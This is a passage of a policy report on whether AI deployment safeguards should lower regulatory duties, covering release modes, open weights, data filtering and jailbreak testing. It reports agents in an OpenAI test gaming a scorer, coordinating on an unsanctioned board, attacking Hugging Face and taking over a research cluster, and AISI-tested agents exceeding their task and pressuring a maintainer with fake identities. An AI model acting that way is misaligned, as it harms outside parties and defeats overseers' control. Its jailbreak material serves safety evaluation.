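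Enforcement would be difficult even if the Act clearly applied. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 people. A team that small would struggle to track what several companies do on their own research clusters, so it would depend heavily on what the companies report.

### The Hugging Face incident

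In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of agents running on several of its models. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results.

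METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators' data also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal-only research model was mainly responsible for the incident. The agents involved obtained some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data.

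OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, more than a week after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The incident gives legislators a strong reason not to treat internal use as the safest release mode. The model most responsible had no outside users, so a rule that lowered the designation most for the narrowest release would have treated it more leniently than the models OpenAI sells. A trigger based on training compute avoids this mistake because it applies whether or not the developer releases the model. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a trigger that covered one would probably have covered the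 other.

The incident does not show that deployment safeguards are useless inside a company, because OpenAI had not applied its customer safeguards to the test. OpenAI later found, in the same kind of test, that the customer setup could cut how often a model would compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

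OpenAI made both estimates after the event, when it knew what to look for, so they may be optimistic. But they suggest that a regulator should ask where a developer's safeguards run as well as how good they are.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. Most of the problems came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5 but has fewer filters.

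AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

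AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access, so the figures are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. But the agent sometimes went beyond its task even when it had everything it needed. When AISI published its report, it was not yet certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

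Vetting would not have prevented this incident, because AISI is a government body that had no wish to attack anyone and would pass any identity check. Vetting keeps out customers with bad intentions, but it does not stop a model from acting badly on behalf of a well-meaning one. This weakens the case for crediting a vetted release that also gives customers fewer filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards, and that the company is developing safety practices for them.

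Other tests went wrong because of simple mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's setup accidentally connected them. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored".

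Regulation may increase the number of such tests. The EU's Code says that evaluators may need versions of a model with minimal safeguards. A credit scheme would also need thorough testing, some of it with the filters off. The scheme's designers should count testing without filters as one of its risks.

### Whether separate duties are enough

Supporters of giving credit for safeguards can reply that risks such as weight theft call for separate duties. Refusing credit for a good misuse classifier removes one of the developer's reasons to improve it, without making the weights harder to steal. A developer with excellent filters could be allowed to send the regulator fewer reports on customer misuse while still meeting the same security requirements as other developers.

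This reply holds when safeguards reduce specific duties, but not when they lower the designation itself under present law. Once a model leaves the EU's upper class, its developer no longer has the duties to protect its weights and report serious incidents. Legislators could tie those duties to a separate criterion, such as training compute, and let safeguards lift only the duties on misuse. But the developer would then keep most of its original obligations, as it would under a conditional exemption.

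The risks are also less separate than the reply assumes. If someone steals the weights, the classifiers that justified the credit no longer limit what the stolen copy can do. The credit therefore makes sense only with good security, which is also a duty in its own right.

A developer cannot show that its deployment safeguards work until it has a product to test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before that point, and the model mainly responsible was never going to become a product. Duties that cover training and testing therefore have to begin before a developer could receive any credit for its deployment safeguards.

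### Duties that should survive

However good a model's deployment safeguards are, its developer should still have to do the following:

- Protect the weights to a standard based on what the model could do without safeguards.
- Assess and report the risks of internal use, including use by contractors and automated agents.
- Contain and monitor the model during training and testing, and give versions with reduced safeguards only to outside testers who do the same.
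- Test the model's full capabilities, since the regulator needs the results to decide how strict the first three duties should be.
- Report serious incidents, including thefts of weights that have not yet hurt anyone.

Anthropic's new practices for outside testers show what the third duty could involve. Before each evaluation, testers should check that the isolated environment is actually isolated and that the task is possible. They should state clearly what the model may and may not do, monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond those limits. These steps would have addressed several of the failures in July, though OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which a routine check could easily miss.

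A regulator can require developers to test a model's full capabilities and still, as suggested earlier, give credit for classifiers with a good record by requiring less frequent outside testing of them. A developer that also applies its safeguards to internal use could ask for somewhat lighter reporting on that use, but it would need to show that the safeguards cover contractors and agents.

Incident reports will be more useful if someone independent can check them. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish which safeguards were active during an incident, what caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI invited METR in after the Hugging Face attack, but a developer with more to hide might not, so the law should require developers to cooperate.

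## How much API access, tiered access and open weights change the risk

When someone misuses a released model, the developer's options depend mostly on the release mode. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for the misuse, block the account, repair the safeguard that failed and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. Regulators can therefore reasonably give some credit for a restricted release, but only while it stays restricted.

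### What the developer can still do

Whoever runs the model controls it. In the United States, that has traditionally been the developer, as Vagle explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

| After release, can the developer... | Vetted access | Public API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| see misuse? | Yes, if it keeps logs | Yes, if it keeps logs | No |
| block an account? | Yes, and it knows whose account it is | Yes, but the user may open another | No, because there are no accounts |
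| repair a safeguard? | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in a new version, which nobody has to install |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

An API keeps all four options open because every request goes through the developer's servers. Being able to fix the model may be the most valuable, since users keep finding jailbreaks. Suppose a new jailbreak lets ten would-be attackers a month get serious help from the invented model. If the model is available only through an API and the developer fixes the problem in two weeks, about five attackers benefit. If the developer has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one. Over three years, 360 could benefit, though the old model will matter less as better ones appear.

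A developer can also withdraw an API model completely, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers after a US export order, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

But a developer might not use the control that an API gives it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. Between those dates, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or to carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot could still have blocked accounts and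 added filters at that point. A regulator should therefore give credit for what a developer does with its control over an API, and not for API access alone.

### Resold access and cheap open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found attackers using both open models and APIs, and published a warning in November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test defenses with AI agents. One such program, Artex, reportedly played a part in a breach at the European Commission.

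The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An illicit reseller typically opens accounts under false names, or buys stolen ones, and sells access to them. The developer sees the reseller's account but may know nothing about the customers using it, and any identity check would have been done on someone else.

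This shows that API access is less controlled than the table suggests, but still very different from open weights. A developer that recognizes a reseller's account can cut off all of the reseller's customers at once. The reseller will probably open another account, but that takes time and money and gives the developer another chance to notice. An attacker running an open model on a rented server never has to go through the model's developer.

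The NCSC named both routes without ranking them, so a regulator cannot tell from its warning whether stricter account checks would do much good. If most attackers could easily switch to an open model, the checks would protect the developer's reputation more than the public. They would do more to protect the public if the model had skills that no open model has yet.

### How tiered access works and fails

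Some legitimate work looks like an attack. A security firm may ask a model to find a flaw in a program and prove it is real by exploiting it, and a criminal could type the same request. A filter that sees only the request has to block both or allow both. Tiered access avoids this problem by also using information about the customer.

A developer can ask for identity documents, proof of employment, a description of the work and a promise to report problems. It can vet an organization, the individuals who will use the model, or both. Users who pass may get fewer refusals or a stronger model. Examples include OpenAI's planned Daybreak Blue program for defenders and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models for defensive security work.

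Vetting has to be very accurate if it replaces filters. In the earlier example, four would-be attackers a year still got serious help from a public model with filters and account checks. Suppose the vetted release has no filters and goes to 500 organizations with 20 users each. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, or loses a password to someone who is, ten attackers a year will get unfiltered help, which is worse than the filtered public release. The vetted release is better only if fewer than one user in 2,500 is malicious or loses a password to an attacker.

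Vetting can fail in several ways:

- The developer vets an organization but not its staff, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.
- A vetted user shares, sells or loses a password.
- The user was trustworthy when the developer checked, but has since changed jobs or fallen out with an employer.
- The developer cannot check the fact that matters. Anthropic disabled its models for everyone in June because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains.

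Tiered access also excludes people who should have access. A bank can fill in the forms more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software that the bank depends on. Researchers in countries without close ties to the developer's government may also find it hard to qualify.

Two precautions would make tiered access safer with little inconvenience to customers. The developer can remove only the filters that block a customer's work, since a security firm, for example, has no obvious need for help with pathogens. It can also keep monitoring vetted accounts. If a hospital's account suddenly starts asking for attacks on industrial control systems, someone else has probably gained access to it. Regulators should give credit for a vetted release only if the developer takes both precautions, because otherwise it has just replaced one safeguard with another.

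### Safeguards inside open weights

Since people can train refusals out of an open model, a lasting safeguard has to keep the model from acquiring the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help with weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, outperforming earlier safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

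This is good evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of the weights, at least for a while. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. The tests also used far less computing than a rich attacker could afford. By the formula in the first section, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost less than $20 at the rental price used there. Finding that much relevant text is probably harder than paying for the computing. It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to a much larger model, which might work out more of the missing material from what remains.

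Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the fine-tuned version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level. The fine-tuned version may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do.

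This was the right kind of test for an open release because it measured what the model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI could publish the weights because gpt-oss was well behind the leading models, so the study is weak evidence for open releases in general. The same test on GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have produced a very different result. The finding may also become outdated, since people can keep combining the same weights with better tools and training methods for years.

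### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a much more capable model, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on the later stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

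Moonshot then measured the effect of the filtering on an internal test of exploiting real, recently disclosed flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks. The filtered model solved 81%, and its predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%. Without filtering, the new training therefore raised the score by about 57 points, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about one sixth.

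Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology because hacking is so close to ordinary programming. A model can be a good programmer without knowing how to handle a biological virus, but it is hard to see how it could be good at fixing security flaws and bad at finding them. Moonshot also started from K3, which had already learned a good deal before the filtering began.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well on these networks as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The filtering may have kept K3.1 Pro from doing even better, but it clearly did not make the model weak at hacking.

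Moonshot deserves some praise for publishing results both with and without its safeguard, which few developers do. But a regulator that gave legal credit simply for using data filtering would have rewarded a model that still solved four out of five tasks. Credit should depend on the test result after filtering, which a developer can already present under EU law as evidence of lower capability.

### Laws that favor openness

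Some laws impose lighter duties on open models, even though open weights remove the developer's control. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The European Commission explains that developers of open-source models are exempt from these requirements if the license is free and open, they don't make money from the model, and they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

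The exemption makes sense because a developer that publishes all this has already given other companies much of what the documentation would contain. The exemption does not cover copyright duties, so the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption does not cover models in the upper class. A developer that published a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could qualify, unless the Commission had designated the model for another reason. The developer of the invented model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could not qualify, even if it gave everything away. The EU therefore reduces paperwork for open models where it expects the risk to be modest, but not where a mistake could be catastrophic.

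Publishing weights is also not enough by itself to meet the conditions, because a license that limits who may use the model could fail them. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive license. Such restrictions do little for safety, because license terms are unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would favor open-source releases. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.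 The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs.

Somewhat oddly, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on a private server abroad, even if the server had only one well-known customer. But it could sell API access to foreigners without permission, or rely on the exemption for weights that were already public, which anyone could download.

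Exempting technology that is already public is practical, because a government cannot keep technology inside its borders once everyone has it. But the exemption also rewards developers for publishing early, and a safety law that copied it would do the same. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which at least gives the authorities some warning.

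### Why people want open models

The AISI post lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting, adapting a model to a specific task, open collaboration and some kinds of AI safety research. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can examine and retrain the model, which few API customers can do.

Open weights also help competition, because a small company can build on a strong model without depending on a larger rival's prices and terms. They make some kinds of scrutiny easier too, since an inspector with a copy of the weights knows exactly which model is being tested, and the developer cannot secretly give the inspector a stricter version.

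Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June shows how useful an API can be in an emergency, but it also shows that a government order to one company can take a tool away from customers all over the world. People who distrust governments or large AI companies can reasonably see this as a danger. An open model protects them from it because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, which also makes misuse hard to stop.

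Moonshot also argues that more organizations can secure their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review, if they can run a capable model themselves. This is plausible, but it depends on defenders fixing flaws at least as fast as attackers find them.

These benefits are good reasons to allow open releases and to avoid burdening them needlessly. But they do not lower the chance that someone will misuse a particular model, so they are a poor basis for calling it less risky.

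### The marginal-risk argument

A better argument is that an open release matters only for the risk it adds beyond existing tools. If attackers can get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or another open model, then publishing one more model adds little risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for judging this marginal risk, but concluded that the research at the time was insufficient to measure it properly.

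Moonshot relied on a version of this argument when it said that it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, so the filtering moved K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it. If the scores are right, people who wanted an open model for hacking already had a slightly better one in V4.1-Flash.

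The comparison with closed models is much less convincing, because the public cannot use those models without safeguards. When Moonshot published an open model about as skilled as Mythos 5, it gave everyone something close to what only Anthropic's selected partners had before. Open models should be compared with the help attackers can actually get, which includes jailbroken closed models but not the full abilities of well-protected ones.

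Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises the number of successful attacks by 10% compared with the tools available the day before. Every developer could call its own contribution minor, yet after ten releases the number would be 2.6 times as high. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, much as OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021.

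It is also hard to decide what counts as an addition. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Taken alone, this supports the marginal-risk argument. But the agency also said that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If an attacker can now try a hundred companies for what it used to cost to try one, the harm may grow substantially even though the technique is old.

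The baseline is also rising quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber operations. It found Kimi K3 much more reliable at such work than the open models Irregular had tested before. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that this gap has roughly held.

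For cyber skills, a restricted release mainly gives defenders a few months to fix the flaws that the newest models can find before open models can find them too. That is a reason to favor restricted access for the most capable models, but a weak reason to restrict a model that is clearly less capable than the best open models.

### What a restricted release justifies

Releasing a model through an API or only to vetted users justifies relaxing some of the developer's duties concerning customer misuse, if the developer can show that it uses its control over access well. A regulator could ask how quickly the developer detects a test attack, blocks the account and repairs a broken filter. A developer with a good record could qualify for the less frequent outside testing suggested earlier. The release mode does not justify a lower designation, because it does not change the model's capabilities,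 and the risks of theft and internal misuse remain.

This credit has to end before the developer publishes the weights. A regulator could restore the full duties afterward, but the developer could no longer perform the most important ones. Fines would not help much either, since the model would still be available to everyone.

Ending the credit on the day of publication would also be too late, because someone has to test the model first. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that developers would not be able to inspect, modify or run it themselves until July 27, which left 11 days for testing. UK AISI and CAISI published their results after a week, but they ran only selected tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They found that K3 was well behind the leading closed models. It did not achieve the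 most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded on about 20.

K3.1 Pro launched 12 days before the deadline for releasing its weights. It was far better at hacking than K3, but AISI didn't publish its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 until about a month after that deadline. If AISI had found something alarming, nobody could have recalled the model.

A developer with credit should therefore have to give notice well before it publishes the weights, and the credit should lapse when it does. Testers would need time to fine-tune the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to compare the result with what is already available. Twelve days looks too short. If the results are bad, the developer can keep the model behind its API and apply for the credit again.

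## What the jailbreak record says about relying on safeguards

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a way around the misuse safeguards of every AI system it had tested. This took its experts ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another. A developer therefore cannot earn regulatory credit by claiming its safeguards are unbreakable, but it might by showing that they are slow and expensive to break and that it notices and fixes weaknesses quickly.

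Most of the evidence concerns universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak gets only one answer or behavior out of a model. The difference matters most for projects with many steps. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker with narrow jailbreaks has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. A reliable universal jailbreak would provide nearly all the answers. But one working exploit may be enough for a cyberattack, so a narrow jailbreak can still do serious damage.

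### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a misuse filter that Anthropic built around a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One screens requests, and the other can stop an answer partway through.

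Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype with safeguards. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained more than six such answers.

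The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version to block information on chemical weapons. It increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests it blocked about 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%.

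The human testers had attacked only the prototype, which was too strict to sell. The study therefore has weaker evidence of robustness for the filter that people could use. A developer that applied for credit by citing both 4,700 hours of testing and a 0.38% increase in refusals would be combining the best figures from two different filters.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past an updated version of its safeguards on eight levels of questions. Four participants passed all eight levels in about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

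### The successors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers retested the original two-classifier design, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The paper's new design judges each answer together with the request that led to it, so it can catch answers that look harmless on their own. It also runs a check of the model's internal signals on all traffic, which takes very little compute, and sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a stronger classifier.

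| System | Testing by people | Universal jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 4,700 hours | None | About 44% |
| Practical version, 2025 | None in the study | Unknown | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Original design, tested again | 695,000 queries | Four | 0.073% |
| Intermediate version | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty program, but outside experts found some | 0.036% |
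| Production version, 2026 | About 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | None | 0.05% |

The production version uses only about 3.5% as much computing as the original design, so computing needs are no longer much of a reason to leave such filters out.

The intermediate version shows that a universal jailbreak can exist even when a bounty program finds none. Participants in the program, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, did not find a universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty program alone, it could honestly have told a regulator that no one had found one. The production version may also have a universal jailbreak that testers have missed.

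The counts are also small. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses (attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions) in the original design and only one in the production version, but they made fewer attempts on the production version. If it were no better than the original, the 198,000 attempts on it would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement is probably real, but this comparison alone does not prove it.

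### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts tested each system for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They found one in ten minutes on the first system because it still had a publicly known weakness. Finding one on the second took over seven hours and required a new attack.

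That is a fortyfold improvement, but from a very low starting point. Seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert, and a well-funded group could hire one. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the second system's safeguards probably do more to stop novices than experts.

The average strength of a developer's safeguards can also be misleading. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, says his AISI team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", since it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Later such figures from the institute were hard to find.

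More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. This supports the incentive argument for giving credit for safeguards, because developers can evidently build better ones if they have a reason to.

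### Differences between developers

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried the same attacks on models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks, which were 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 that an experienced tester chose. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

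| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

All four companies had access to published descriptions of defenses that would have stopped these attacks. A regulator that gave credit to any developer with refusal training and classifiers would have treated a model that cost $58 to break much like one that cost at least 240 times as much to break.

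A new version of a model can also be better protected in one area and worse in others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but found as many or more on the newer model in each of the other areas. Credit for safeguards against biological misuse should not extend to cyberattacks, or to the next version without another test.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others. As with open models, strong safeguards on one model therefore protect the public mainly from misuse of abilities that other models lack.

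### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and none of them works. If a share p of the attacks in the pool would work, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1000.

It falls below 5% once p is above about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of the pool would work.

Finding no working jailbreak in 1,000 random trials does not rule out hundreds of thousands of them. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3% of those worked, there would be more than 300,000 working jailbreaks, and the trials could still miss them all.

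The bound also applies only to attacks chosen the way the tester chose them, and attackers do not choose at random. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert used the same building blocks and had not tailored the attacks to either model.

Attackers can also keep trying, and one success may be all they need. If one attack in 10,000 works, a model has a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 random attacks. But if 100 people each make 1,000 independent attempts after its release, they should find about ten jailbreaks. They can then post the best one online, so one person pays to find it and everyone else gets it almost free. If 1,000 people instead split the cost of a jailbreak that took $14,000 to find, each would pay only $14.

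Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They say such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models. Their results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore little evidence of how well those models resist the attackers most likely to succeed. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, but rarely counted a failed attack as a success.

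The costs in the table need careful interpretation for a similar reason. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak, based on 63 successes. The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a lower limit that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. The real cost could be far higher, or a cleverer method could find a jailbreak for less. Failure to find a jailbreak is good evidence that finding one is expensive only when skilled people have searched hard, with good tools and a strong incentive to succeed.

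Test conditions can make an attacker's job look easier or harder than it is. Sharma and colleagues told participants which of their answers had met the standard, which is more help than a real attacker without expertise would get. But they paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to try for more detail.

A regulator would also have to define "universal". An attack that got eight of ten answers would meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold but not a standard that required all ten. Without a common definition, a developer could truthfully report "no universal jailbreaks" by choosing a strict one.

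### A scale for severity

In June 2026, after the US government restricted two of its models over a reported bypass, Anthropic proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
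- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

A prompt that anyone can copy from a web forum, but that gets only routine advice available from older models, would score high on the last two criteria and low on capability gain. If a team of specialists spent 100 hours finding a way to unlock most of a model's hacking skills and told only the developer, that jailbreak would score high on capability gain and breadth but low on discoverability. The second jailbreak is still more important, because its discoverability score would jump as soon as someone published it.

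A regulator deciding on credit for safeguards should therefore give the most weight to capability gain and breadth, which describe what the safeguards failed to stop. The other two factors are more useful for deciding how fast the developer must act. Capability gain must be measured against a fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's framework.

Whoever scores the jailbreaks will have a lot of influence. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor, meaning they unlocked only behavior unlikely to be dangerous. That may well be right, but a developer has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product.

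The scale has spread within the industry, but it is not yet an agreed standard. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft it had developed with Project Glasswing partners. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), the draft rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). In November, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system modeled on the one used for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it closely resembles Anthropic's. As of early December, there was no obvious sign that a law or regulator had adopted either scale.

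### False alarms

A filter can stop more attacks by refusing more requests, but most of the people it refuses will be legitimate users. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, and ten of them are serious attempts to build a weapon. If the filter refuses 0.05% of conversations, it refuses 5,000 a day. Even if it catches all ten attempts, the other 4,990 refusals affect legitimate users.

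False alarms do not fall evenly on everyone, so an overall rate of 0.05% can mean a much higher rate for some users. If chemistry and biology made up 1% of conversations and all the refusals fell there, the filter would refuse one in 20 of those conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that their practical version's false alarms were more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

In cybersecurity, false alarms from safeguards can make people less safe because they block defenders. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. After the bypass in June, it added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older, less capable model, so most users still get an answer.

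A credit scheme that counted only blocked attacks would encourage developers to make their filters too strict. Developers should have to report both false alarms and jailbreak results for the same version of the safeguards, with separate false-alarm figures for the professions most affected. A regulator could then refuse credit for a system like the 2025 prototype, however well it blocked attacks.

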